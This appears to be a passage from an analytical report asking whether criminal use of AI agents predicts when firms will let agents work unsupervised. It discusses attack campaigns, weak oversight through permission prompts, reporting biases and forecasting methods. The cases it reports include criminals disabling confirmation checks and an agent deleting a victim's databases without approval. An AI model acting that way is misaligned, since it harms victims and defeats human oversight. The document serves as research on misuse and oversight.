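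The foundation released patches on 21 October. Many people feared that attackers would use AI to break into vast numbers of websites before their owners could install the patches. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first exploitation attempts to 17 October, four days before the release. *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow as experts downplay viability* (Greig, 2026) attributes some attempts to botnets, which suggests that ordinary criminals joined in within days.

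For the first week, however, nobody could identify a real victim. Constantin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, while German, Dutch and Japanese officials said none had worked. Experts told Greig that most published exploits worked only in ideal laboratory conditions.

SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that, as of 26 October, one laboratory's decoy servers had received more than 50,000 malicious requests from over 600 addresses. A researcher had recorded 35 successful attacks, but on decoys he had deliberately made easy to exploit. There were no public reports of a successful attack on a real organisation, and two security companies had backed away from more alarming statements.

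Some real break-ins had already happened. Three days later, Greig (2026) reported in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* that the security company GreyNoise had seen at least six successful exploitations. Another company, Dream, had found 24 compromised firewalls, most of them attacked on 23 and 24 October. The report came less than a week after the attacks, but until then anyone following the news would have thought that the exploits had failed outside the laboratory.

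Dream attributes its cases to a Chinese actor because of the language and tools involved. The attacker narrowed about 19,000 firewalls to 240 targets and concentrated on two that appeared to belong to a network linked to the US government. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) describes the exploit as AI-assisted. Dream also found signs of Claude Code and two Chinese models. The choice of targets suggests espionage, so the campaign is weak evidence about criminals, although nobody has shown that the attacker works for a government.

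The difficulty of the exploit seems to be the main reason there was no wave of break-ins. It had to be adapted to each kind of target, and few attackers could do that quickly, with or without AI. Three months earlier, attackers had needed less than 48 hours to mass-exploit two easier flaws in WordPress, a popular program for running websites. *wp2shell in the wild under 48 hours from patch to mass exploitation*, by the security company ELLIO, reports that attackers worked out the attack from the patch within hours. ELLIO recorded more than 11,500 sessions from 241 addresses in four days, but only a handful of them tried to take over a site completely.

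The alarm about PHP was still in dispute in December, when Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. It is clearer that AI-assisted researchers had working exploits before the first recorded attack attempt and used their head start to get the flaws fixed. The episode is much weaker evidence about autonomy, because a botnet can send a million requests without any agent, and none of the public counts separate attempts by agents from those by ordinary programs.

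### The adoption claim

By the documented dates, criminals did not adopt agents before legitimate users in any of the five uses. At most, they could have had a small, hidden lead in security testing or voice calls. But the first criminals follow quickly, and a new agent will probably have some criminal users within about six months of its release.

Criminals may still have been ahead of slower industries. A gang that screened victims with voice bots in 2025 was ahead of any call centre that still relied entirely on people, though official surveys do not record agent use in enough detail to show how many call centres that was. Software companies were ahead of both. Insurers and hospitals may therefore get a more useful early warning from watching programmers than from watching criminals.

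### Who leaves agents alone?

A comparison of how much criminals and businesses delegate to agents has to match the tasks, or it will only show that they do different work. Programming is the easiest task to compare. The criminal behind GTG-2002 apparently switched off confirmation prompts, which is a common choice in Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of all interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. Users approve 97% of the permission prompts they do see.

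Even users who keep the prompts may not be supervising much. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers stopped it. They caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in the session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, in which a second AI system reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

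The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real programmer, and Anthropic was promoting the product that won. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it would still miss 11% of such cases. The study still weakens the usual contrast between careful firms and careless criminals, because requiring a click for every action may give a firm very little protection.

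Some firms now have people review an agent's finished work instead of each step. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, agents work overnight in auto mode and engineers review the results in the morning. Claude Code users also pay more attention to plans than to single actions, rejecting 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its permission requests.

Criminals who use agents heavily, such as the ShinyHunters affiliates, also mainly check the beginning and the end of the work. The attacker in The DFIR Report's case automated the exploitation of new victims but personally sorted the access gained and checked what the system had stolen.

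Companies and criminals differ in how they check an agent while it works. A company's agent usually has restricted permissions, often works on a copy of the code that can be restored, and increasingly has a second AI checking it. Anthropic's auto mode includes such a check, but a data thief could hardly use it, because Anthropic designed it never to approve sending secrets to an outside destination. The thief's agent therefore works without a check by either a second AI or a person.

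Security testing shows the difference more clearly, because lawful testers and criminals use similar tools. A lawful tester needs the owner's permission and an agreed list of targets, and XBOW staff reviewed its agent's findings before submitting them to HackerOne. On the criminal side, GTG-50020 let agents on an open-source testing platform attack live web applications unsupervised, and JADEPUFFER's agent deleted a victim's databases without approval. Anthropic advises legitimate users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even in auto mode.

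Criminal and lawful users differ less in how freely they let agents talk to strangers. The 4,700 dating personas wrote to people without human approval, but so do many customer service bots. Anthropic lists sorting customer service requests among the more autonomous uses in its data. The main difference is that the personas hid that they were automated, which doesn't mean they were given more freedom.

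Legitimate users may be ahead of criminals in letting agents handle money. Trading cryptocurrency for profit scored 7.7 out of 10 for autonomy in Anthropic's data, among the highest of any activity, although Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real. There is still no documented case of a gang letting an agent trade with the gang's own money.

The claim that criminals delegate more to agents is therefore partly right. Some criminals leave agents unsupervised in other people's computer systems, where a lawful firm would want permission, limits and a review. There is no good evidence that criminals delegate more in programming or conversation. Most probably delegate less than an experienced programmer does, because they still use chatbots and copy the answers.

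A firmer conclusion would require knowing how often criminals bypassed permission checks. Claude Code users as a whole did so in 25% of sessions, but nobody has published the same figure for criminals. Investigators also chose the criminal cases because they were unusual, while the data on legitimate use include routine requests, such as a hobbyist asking an agent to fix a web page.

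## What distorts the count of criminal AI cases?

A crime committed with an AI agent becomes a published case only if somebody notices the crime, discovers that an agent took part and decides to write about it. Most of these crimes probably never become published cases, and the share that does changes from year to year. Forecasters who use the number of published cases are therefore measuring detection and reporting as well as crime.

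### From the crime to the report

Some victims never notice the crime. For example, a man who buys $40 of coins in a dating app may never learn that he was writing to a machine. Other victims notice the crime but not the use of AI, which is the main weakness of the FBI's complaint figures.

Investigators can miss the AI too, because an agent often leaves the same traces as a person. If an agent logs in with a stolen password, the victim's records show a valid login. JADEPUFFER's agent was unusually easy to identify because of the comments in its code.

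The AI company has better evidence, since it can see the user's instructions and how the agent responded. But it has no records of criminals who run open-weight models on their own hardware. It may also keep a case private to protect a victim or a police investigation, or because its safeguards failed. Guru and colleagues analysed 832 of the accounts that Anthropic investigated and banned that year, but they don't give the total.

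Some of those accounts may have had no victim. The risk score gives points for working malware even when there is no sign that anyone used it, so that defenders hear about it early. That makes sense for a warning system, but such an account isn't evidence of a completed crime.

Cases can also be discovered very late. In September 2025 researchers found MalTerminal, a program that asks a chatbot to write ransomware or remote-control code. In *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, a study for Trend Micro, Ciancaglini and Sancho note that the program relies on a connection OpenAI phased out in November 2023, so it was presumably at least 22 months old when it was found. If a criminal wrote it, criminals started using programs that call a model at most 41 months after legitimate developers did, not 60 months as calculated earlier. But Ciancaglini and Sancho name neither an author nor a victim,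 so MalTerminal may have been an experiment.

To see how these losses add up, suppose criminals commit 1,000 crimes in a year with unsupervised agents. Victims notice 500, and investigators examine 100 of those. They find signs of an agent in 20 and publish five. The published share is

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.5%.

These numbers are invented, but real shares multiply in the same way. Doubling any one of the four doubles the number of published cases, so a better detection tool or a company's decision to publish more often can look like a rise in crime.

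### More reports without more crime

A simpler example uses one detection rate for all these steps. In the first year there are 100 cases, all on AI companies' models, and investigators detect and publish 5% of them. In the second year they detect 15%. In the third year criminals double their use of agents but run most of them on their own machines, where investigators detect 2.5% of cases.

| Year | Cases on companies' models | Cases on criminals' own machines | Published reports |
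|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 100 | 0 | 15 |
| 3 | 40 | 160 | 6 + 4 = 10 |

Reports triple in the second year although criminals have changed nothing. In the third year they fall by a third while criminal use doubles.

Chance also affects the count when the numbers are this small. If 100 cases occur each year and each independently has a 5% chance of detection, about a quarter of years will produce three reports or fewer, and about another quarter will produce seven or more.

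After studying the 832 accounts, Anthropic updated its automated safeguards to catch more of the riskiest behaviour. If it bans more users for that behaviour next year, some of the increase will come from the update.

It is less clear how far criminals have moved to running AI on their own machines. Flashpoint described such a shift in mid-2026, but at the end of 2025 Ciancaglini and Sancho found no homegrown models running on dedicated criminal infrastructure. One service, Xanthorox, charged $300 a month for a model that supposedly ran locally, but their analysis suggests it secretly passed requests to mainstream models from companies such as Google. AI companies may therefore still be able to see the activity of some criminals who think it is hidden from them.

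A single case can also produce many reports. On 3 July 2026, The Next Web's *Researchers say an AI agent just ran a ransomware attack* described JADEPUFFER as an attack with "no human at the keyboard". That description needed correcting within four days. Scholes's *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (2026) cited a colleague at the security company Expel who pointed out that a person still directed the model. McCann's *Industry Alarmed as First Agentic AI Ransomware Attack Is Discovered* (2026) and HSToday's *The ‘First’ AI-Run Ransomware Attack Still Needed a Human to Begin* covered Sysdig's clarification that a person had chosen the victim and supplied stolen credentials.

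Other sites kept the original version. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident monitor, a database run by an organisation of mostly rich countries, describes the attack as happening "without human intervention". WatchGuard's *Ransomware Tracker (Entry #356): JADEPUFFER* uses the same phrase but acknowledges that most of the information comes from Sysdig. In October, Brandefense's *Agentic Ransomware* (2026) still described the case as a single vendor's report. Treating these seven pages as separate cases would count the same investigation seven times.

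### Who gains from an alarming report?

Security companies sell protection, so they benefit when customers are worried. Hughes and colleagues warn of clear incentives to present small experiments as a major phenomenon. They add that security and AI companies generally don't release the data behind their reports.

AI companies have mixed incentives to report criminal use of their models. A report on a banned criminal shows that the company is vigilant and advertises the model's capabilities. Hughes and colleagues apply the term "criti-hype", meaning warnings that make a technology seem more powerful, to predictions that AI will take over the world. They think these predictions attract investors and encourage rules that only large companies can meet. Reports of AI crime could have a similar effect. But each case also reveals a failure of the company's safeguards, which is a reason to publish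 fewer cases.

Police forces need money and legal powers, and a frightening new threat helps them argue for both. Their warnings may still be true, but when Europol writes that criminals have begun to use agents that can carry out whole criminal workflows, and gives no example, outsiders can't tell whether the claim is based on real cases or is meant to win resources.

The strongest argument for using company reports is that only the AI supplier can routinely see what a criminal asked an agent to do and which steps he approved. A forecaster who ignored every interested party would lose most of the available information on autonomy. Companies also share some of their findings. For instance, Verizon included some of Guru and colleagues' results in its 2026 report on data breaches.

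Companies also have reasons to correct one another, as Expel did with JADEPUFFER. Some publish findings that go against their commercial interest, and these deserve extra weight. Trend Micro sells protection against AI-driven attacks, yet its researchers Ciancaglini and Sancho doubt that malware which gets its code from a model will become common. The AI company can disable such malware by cancelling the access key it uses. The model also writes different code each time, so if a criminal sent the same request to 100 infected machines, the code would fail on some of them.

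### The claim that AI drove 80% of ransomware

*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, April 2025) claimed that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks in 2023 and 2024. Two of its four authors were researchers at the MIT Sloan School of Management, and the other two worked for Safe Security, a security company.

The paper labelled eight gangs as users of AI and counted all their attacks, without looking for AI in each one. The eight totals, from 815 attacks by LockBit to 74 by Funksec, add up to 2,272, the paper's figure for attacks by "AI-enabled" groups. If one member of LockBit had once used a chatbot to translate a ransom note, all 815 of the gang's attacks would have counted.

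The total used to calculate the 80.83% is also unreliable. The paper gives 2,811 as the number of recorded ransomware attacks in 2023–2024, but that is exactly the sum of the 2024 figures for ten gangs in a later table. The 80.83% is therefore eight gangs' share of the attacks by those ten, and it leaves out every other ransomware gang. The remaining two of the ten are Play, with 340 attacks, and Medusa, with 199. The table's title calls all ten gangs "AI associated", which would make the share 100%.

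The evidence that these gangs used AI was also weak. For Akira, Siegel and colleagues cite a web page on which experts warn that the gang was "poised" to launch AI-driven attacks in 2025, which is a prediction about the following year. They also present WannaCry and NotPetya as AI-powered, but both date from 2017 and spread by following fixed rules.

The claim spread anyway. In September 2025, Sivesind (2025) wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that AI had powered more than 2,272 attacks and that the statistic "isn't theoretical".

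Later that year the security researcher Kevin Beaumont, who tracks many of the gangs himself, called the findings "almost complete nonsense", according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*. He noted that the paper described Emotet, malware he said had disappeared years earlier, as AI-driven. MIT Sloan replaced the paper with a note saying it was "being updated based on some recent reviews", and the accompanying blog post got a more neutral title, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*. Siegel replied that the main points were that AI use in ransomware was growing, that companies could prepare, and that "we should find a way to measure it". His last point is fair, but it is hard to reconcile with a figure given to two decimal places.

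Beaumont's evidence has limits too. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes him as saying that companies that investigate break-ins still blame familiar causes such as stolen passwords and unpatched devices. But an AI agent can use a stolen password as easily as a person can, and JADEPUFFER's did, so records of how intruders got in can't show how many of them used AI. Beaumont also wrote that generative AI ransomware "is not a thing", a claim that became outdated in the summer of 2026.

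### PromptLock, the ransomware from a university

On 27 August 2025 the security company ESET (2025) said it had discovered the first AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. The program contained instructions for an open-weight OpenAI model, which turned them into short scripts that searched a computer's files, copied some of them and encrypted them. Because the model could run without OpenAI's servers, the company would have had no records of an attack.

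ESET found PromptLock on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for many antivirus products to check. ESET's *First known AI-powered ransomware uncovered* (2025) said that nobody had seen it in a real attack and that it was probably a proof of concept or unfinished. Some coverage dropped this caution, and iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware* reports that ESET had judged it to be functional ransomware made by criminals.

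PromptLock was actually made by researchers at New York University. Md Raz, a doctoral student and their paper's lead author, explains in CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’* that they had uploaded the program during final testing. According to iTnews, they had not clearly marked it as academic work, and it did not function outside the laboratory. The paper, *Ransomware 3.0* (2025), acknowledges that the prototype could not spread between machines or maintain its access. Raz thought the coverage was so widespread because the program was presented as malware "in the wild".

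ESET added a correction on 3 September but stood by its claim that PromptLock was the first known AI-powered ransomware. The claim is defensible as a description of a program, but PromptLock was never part of a crime. NYU Tandon states in *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* that it "was not actual malware". The OECD's *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025) handles the distinction well by classing PromptLock as a hazard, meaning a credible source of future harm, rather than an incident.

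Later reports did not reflect the correction. In its report on the second half of 2025, ESET wrote that AI-powered malware had "moved from theory to reality" with the discovery of PromptLock, although it added that criminals still used AI mainly for phishing and scams. Digital Watch's *AI malware emerges as major cybersecurity threat*, which draws on that report, cited PromptLock as an example of an "active threat".

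PromptLock is also one of five programs that Ciancaglini and Sancho list in a table of AI malware. The Russian state group APT28 used one of the others against Ukraine, PROMPTFLUX was unfinished, and MalTerminal has no known victim. Criminals may have used the fifth, a password stealer called QUIETVAULT, in real attacks, but Google did not say who was behind it. A forecaster who counted all five programs as criminal cases would therefore overcount by at least four.

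### Scoring the predictions

On 25 November 2025, Trend Micro (2025) predicted that 2026 would be the year cybercrime "stopped being a service industry and became a fully automated one". Ryan Flores, who leads its forward-looking threat research, expected agents to "discover, exploit, and monetize weaknesses without human input". Ciancaglini and Sancho belong to the same research team, but they expected "incremental" change in 2026, with better tools and no sudden explosion.

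The table compares these and earlier forecasts with the cases documented by early December 2026.

| Forecast | Made | What had happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend Micro: cybercrime becomes fully automated in 2026 | November 2025 | Some highly autonomous break-ins, but people still chose victims and ran most of the extortion | Wrong |
| Ciancaglini and Sancho: gradual improvement in 2026 | Around the end of 2025 | Most criminals used AI to save labour, while a few gave agents much more freedom | Mostly right |
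| National Cyber Security Centre: fully automated, advanced attacks unlikely before 2027 | May 2025 | No documented case | Right so far |
| Experts cited by Axios: fully autonomous attacks within 12 to 18 months | By November 2025 | No documented case without human preparation | Open until about May 2027 |
| Traficom: malware that plans its own attacks is more than five years away | December 2022 | JADEPUFFER's agent planned most of its steps after three and a half years | Probably too cautious |

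Trend Micro's forecast was partly right about what agents would do, since some found and exploited weaknesses unsupervised in 2026. Making money was the hardest part to automate. The ShinyHunters affiliates handled extortion themselves, and JADEPUFFER's agent failed to save the key that a paying victim would have needed. The dating apps came closest to automating it, because their AI personas encouraged small purchases without a person writing the messages. But cybercrime remained a service industry, with criminals selling one another tools, stolen accounts and access throughout the year.

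Whether Traficom's prediction came true depends on what it meant by "malware". JADEPUFFER's agent directed the attack from outside the victim's computer, but Traficom may have meant a program that carries its own planning ability into that computer. Europol's 2025 warning that autonomous AI "could" lead to AI-controlled criminal networks can't be scored because it has no date.

### Evidence that holds up

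Recovered code is useful because other people can examine it. ESET published identifiers for its PromptLock samples, so anyone with a copy could check that they had the same program. But code only shows what a program was built to do. Evidence that a criminal used it has to come from a victim's records or some other trace.

Session logs are the best evidence of autonomy. An AI company's logs can show the instructions, the agent's actions and any approvals in between, while a victim's logs show only the actions and their timing. But the company usually decides which parts outsiders see.

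Court records take longer to appear but can establish who committed a crime and how much money changed hands. The Californian who rented out hijacked computers in 2004 later pleaded guilty, so there is little doubt about what he did. In a trial, the defence can also challenge the evidence, whereas a company's report is rarely challenged this way. However, prosecutors seldom need to prove how independently the software acted, so a conviction may not establish this.

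A second party's confirmation helps only if that party has its own evidence. Microsoft's report on the 2026 Russian espionage operation supports Anthropic's claim that the attacks took place, but not Anthropic's account of how autonomous the agents were. Outsiders had no records they could use to check Anthropic's account of the November 2025 espionage case.

Even well-documented cases can't show how common a practice is, because investigators choose which ones to pursue and publish. The share of cases that involve a practice is somewhat more reliable than the total. If agents worked unsupervised in two of five published cases one year and six of 15 the next, the total has tripled but the share is still 40%. This would happen if investigators got equally better at detecting every kind of case. But the share is misleading if they find one kind more easily, and an unsupervised agent that sends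 several commands a second is probably easier to recognise than a person copying answers from a chatbot.

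## Does criminal use forecast better than other evidence, and how could it be tracked?

Criminal use is worth tracking only if it adds something to the other evidence forecasters have about when firms will let agents work unsupervised. Most criminal cases never become public. The other evidence comes from researchers who test agents directly, AI companies that publish data on how people use agents, and outside assessors who have begun to examine the companies' internal records.

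### Tests of what agents can do

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in programming, machine learning and computer security, and times them. It has an agent attempt each task six times and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance is 50%. As METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, this is not the length of time an agent can work alone.

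The latest figures come from METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). If this rate continued, the task length would grow tenfold in a year.

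The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans, the doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in those times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The same proportional growth may also represent different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from three minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

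METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, because a computer must be able to score them. In November METR added some that need judgment, such as designing a test of AI for METR's own research. Its staff considered none of the AI-designed tests good enough to use. An insurer deciding whether to let an agent settle claims would learn more from tasks like these, but METR has only a few.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures time horizons for computer attacks at an 80% success rate. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon doubled every eight months, which implies almost a threefold rise in a year. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly a sixfold rise in a year. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that two later models exceeded even the faster trend, and that the newest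 models were nearing the limits of the tests.

AISI also runs simulated break-ins, but the networks are small and undefended, and the agent starts inside them. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step simulated intrusion, but struggled in a well-protected environment with active defenders. A high score is therefore an early sign of what attackers may soon attempt, but a weaker sign that they will succeed.

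### Usage data and outside assessments

Usage data measure delegation directly. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described agents taking on increasingly complex work for its researchers, while people still set the priorities and judged the results. In November, OpenAI said agents had finished 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

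In METR's tests, the halfway point is about a work week, more than ten times as long. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds an even larger gap at an 80% success rate, where horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. These comparisons are rough because Naam estimated the METR-style horizons from other benchmark scores, and employees may assign some tasks that nobody could finish. Still, forecasters who expect firms to delegate week-long tasks as soon as METR's chart reaches a week will probably be far too early.

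OpenAI's researchers are unusual users, and a hospital may follow them by years or never. The company also chooses which figures to publish.

Outside assessors can see evidence before the public does. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out a week after they finished. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main estimate as 1.9 times the former pace of model improvement, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis. Across that range, an advance that the old trend placed twelve months away would arrive in four to eleven months.

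This is useful for forecasting the next models. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the coming year. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. Assessments can also arrive late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that models from 15 July had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, but it published the review 16 weeks later.

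| Evidence | Latest figure | Best at forecasting | When it arrives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | About a work week, doubling every 3.6 months | Software tasks agents will be able to do | Usually weeks after a model's release | Tidy tasks, and uncertain times for long ones |
| AISI's cyber tests | Doubling every 4.7 months, since exceeded | Attacks agents will be able to attempt | Sometimes before general release | Few active defenders |
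| OpenAI's usage data | 46% success on tasks of two to four hours | Delegation at firms that adopt later | After the use has begun | Unusual users |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic | Progress about 1.9 times as fast as before | Arrival of better models | A week after an eleven-week visit | Redacted evidence |
| Criminal cases | A few highly autonomous break-ins in 2026 | Criminal harm | Days to nine months after the crime | Few cases, chosen for being unusual |

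### What is one sighting worth?

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance that firms will delegate a given task within a year at 30%, and then learns that criminals already delegate it. How far she should raise her estimate depends on two rates. The hit rate, h, is the share of later-delegated tasks for which a criminal sighting came first. The false-alarm rate, f, is the share of the other tasks for which there was a sighting anyway. By Bayes' rule, her new estimate is

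0.3h / (0.3h + 0.7f).

If h is 60% and f is 40%, the sighting raises her estimate only to 39%. If h is still 60% but f is 10%, it rises to 72%. The difference comes entirely from the false alarms, which people who call criminals early adopters seldom count.

A lack of sightings is informative too, but only if investigators find most cases. With rates of 60% and 10%, seeing none should lower the estimate from 30% to 16%. If investigators discover only one case in ten, the observed rates fall to 6% and 1%. A sighting would still raise the estimate to 72%, because the ratio between the rates hasn't changed, but seeing none would lower it only to 29%.

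False reports distort a forecast more when genuine sightings are rare. Suppose 5% of tasks with no genuine sighting get a false report, perhaps because someone mistakes a university's prototype for criminal use. The forecaster can't tell false reports from genuine ones, so a report now raises her estimate to only 44%.

None of the studies of criminal AI use described so far gives a hit rate or a false-alarm rate. The earlier comparison of five uses can't provide a false-alarm rate because it covered only uses that legitimate users had already taken up. That excluded any false alarms, meaning tasks that criminals delegated to AI but firms never did.

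Even if both rates are good, sightings of criminal use could be useless to someone who already follows capability tests. Imagine 100 tasks, 30 of which firms will delegate to agents within a year. Agents pass a capability test on 40 of the tasks, and firms will delegate 28 of those. Criminals are seen delegating 20 of the 40, including 14 of the 28, and none of the tasks that agents fail. A sighting raises the estimated chance that firms will delegate a task from 30% to 70%, but so does passing the test, and the estimate stays at 70% if a sighting follows.

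### Counting the advertisements

A regular count would be better than waiting for striking cases. Dupont suggested to Help Net Security that researchers monitor forums, markets and Telegram channels to measure the share of criminal products advertised as AI-powered or AI-enabled. He argues that sellers have little reason to hide this because it gives them an advantage over competitors. Once the share passed certain thresholds, researchers could be more confident that criminal AI was moving from an experimental to an industrial phase.

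The data exist. Flare, which supplied the threads for Dupont's forum study, was collecting about 150,000 posts a day from forums and markets in November 2025. A share also has an advantage over the raw counts threat intelligence companies publish, because it doesn't automatically rise when a company monitors more channels.

Dupont did not name the thresholds in that interview. His study with Whelan and Paquette uses Everett Rogers's theory of how innovations spread, which calls the first 2.5% of adopters innovators, the next 13.5% early adopters and the next 34% the early majority. One could therefore use 2.5%, 16% and 50% as thresholds. But Rogers's percentages refer to people who adopt something, and half of all advertisements could mention AI even if hardly anyone bought the products.

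Dupont accepts that advertising AI isn't the same as adopting it, but thinks it indicates which way adoption is heading. However, sellers exaggerate, and may exaggerate more in some years than in others. Suppose 100 of 1,000 advertisements mention AI one year and 300 of 1,000 do the next, while only 80 of the advertised products use it each year. The share of advertisements mentioning AI triples from 10% to 30%, even though the number of products using it hasn't changed.

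The share could also fall while use rises. Dupont and colleagues quote a programmer who promoted his software by stressing that it was *not* AI-generated. If buyers come to associate AI with shoddy work, or take it for granted, sellers will stop mentioning AI.

Researchers could correct for some of this by regularly buying a random sample of the advertised products, much as Lin and colleagues did. If 30% of advertisements claimed to use AI and a third of the purchased products contained AI that worked, the corrected share would be 10%. But this would mean paying criminals, so few universities would approve it on a large scale.

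To forecast autonomy, the researchers would also need to separately count products that supposedly run without an operator, because the label "AI-powered" also covers products that rely on people. The seller of automated scam calls in Dupont and colleagues' data, for example, offered either to have the AI speak to victims or to have it forward them to the customer's own call centre.

Dupont and colleagues also suggest that police flood criminal markets with bogus AI products so that buyers lose trust in the real ones. If the police did this without telling the researchers, the bogus listings would raise the share of advertisements mentioning AI and distort the count.

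### A test with the tasks fixed in advance

A prospective test could measure the missing rates. Researchers would first publish a list of perhaps 40 tasks that both criminals and firms have reason to do, such as phoning strangers, searching stolen or purchased data for valuable records, finding flaws in websites and making payments from one's own account. For each task, they would specify a level of autonomy, such as one where a person only observes. They would have to keep tasks that neither side delegated on the list, since dropping them would hide the false alarms.

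The researchers would then date first use and routine use by both criminals and firms. Legitimate use might count as routine when a quarter of surveyed firms that do the task delegate it. Researchers can't survey criminals this way, so criminal use might count as routine when there are documented cases from five unconnected groups. Separate teams should date criminal and legitimate use without seeing each other's results, because someone who has just found a criminal case in March may be tempted to date an ambiguous product launch to April.

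A sighting would count from the day of its publication, so one that came out after firms had delegated the task would be a miss. After a year the results might look like this invented example:

| | Firms delegated the task | Firms did not |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal sighting published first | 7 hits | 3 false alarms |
| No sighting in time | 5 misses | 25 correct silences |

The hit rate is 7 out of 12, or 58%, and the false-alarm rate is 3 out of 28, or 11%. These rates would be promising, but the sample is small. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to 85% for the hit rate and from about 2% to 28% for the false-alarm rate. The real uncertainty would be greater, because one new model can make ten tasks feasible in the same month, and those ten are not independent observations. The test would probably have to run for several years.

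The most important comparison is with a forecast made from capability tests alone. One forecaster would get METR's and AISI's results and give a probability for each task. A second would get the same results plus the criminal sightings. A third could get the test results plus data on what programmers delegate to agents, since they adopted them before most other workers.

A proper scoring rule could test whether evidence of criminal use improves forecasts. Such a rule gives forecasters their best expected score when they state what they believe, and Fithian uses such rules to compare ways of estimating time horizons. The simplest is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability, o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower is better. Suppose tests alone suggest a 50% chance that firms will delegate a task, and a sighting of criminal use raises this to 70%. The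 score then improves from 0.25 to 0.09 if firms delegate the task, but worsens to 0.49 if they don't. Using the sighting therefore improves the average score only if firms delegate more than 60% of such tasks.

Forecasters already do something similar with capability. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast that METR's longest 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of exceeding about 40 hours. Seven weeks later, after a new model had scored about 12 hours, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). By November the horizon was about a work week, close to the top of that range, although METR had changed its set of tasks. Anyone can check how far off Cotra's forecast was because it included a date and a range, which forecasts based on crime rarely do.

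### Proof that something works outside the laboratory

Capability tests are better evidence than criminal cases for most questions about what agents can do, because testers know how many attempts failed. But a criminal case can show whether an agent works in an environment that nobody has arranged for it, which a test leaves uncertain. The PHP exploits of October 2026, for example, worked in the laboratory but failed against most real targets. When an agent gets a ShinyHunters affiliate from one stolen token to control of a company's cloud systems, it has succeeded under real conditions.

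The dating apps provide similar proof for conversation. Gressel and colleagues had tested their agent on only 22 volunteers, while the studio showed that a business can run such a system at large scale with real customers. A legitimate company that wanted an agent to answer its customers could learn from this that an agent can handle the volume, but not that its answers would be accurate.

The attacker's motive doesn't matter when judging what agents can do in real networks. Csernatoni and Pawlak describe the Chinese campaign of 2025 as the first publicly reported large-scale operation of its kind. It is as good evidence of agents' abilities as a gang's attack would have been, though it is weak evidence of what gangs will do.

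A single success is very weak evidence of reliability. If an agent succeeds against only 0.3% of targets, a criminal who tries 1,000 of them still has a 95% chance of at least one success, and that success is more likely to reach the news than the failures. A retailer that needs its agent to be right 99.5% of the time before it can stop checking refunds can't infer much from such a case.

A criminal case may not prove that using agents for the task is affordable. An attacker using a stolen account can keep agents running for days, while a firm that paid for the same computing time might find it cheaper to hire a person. A case would be more useful to firms if investigators published the number of attempts and the computing cost along with the result.

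### How much criminal harm is coming?

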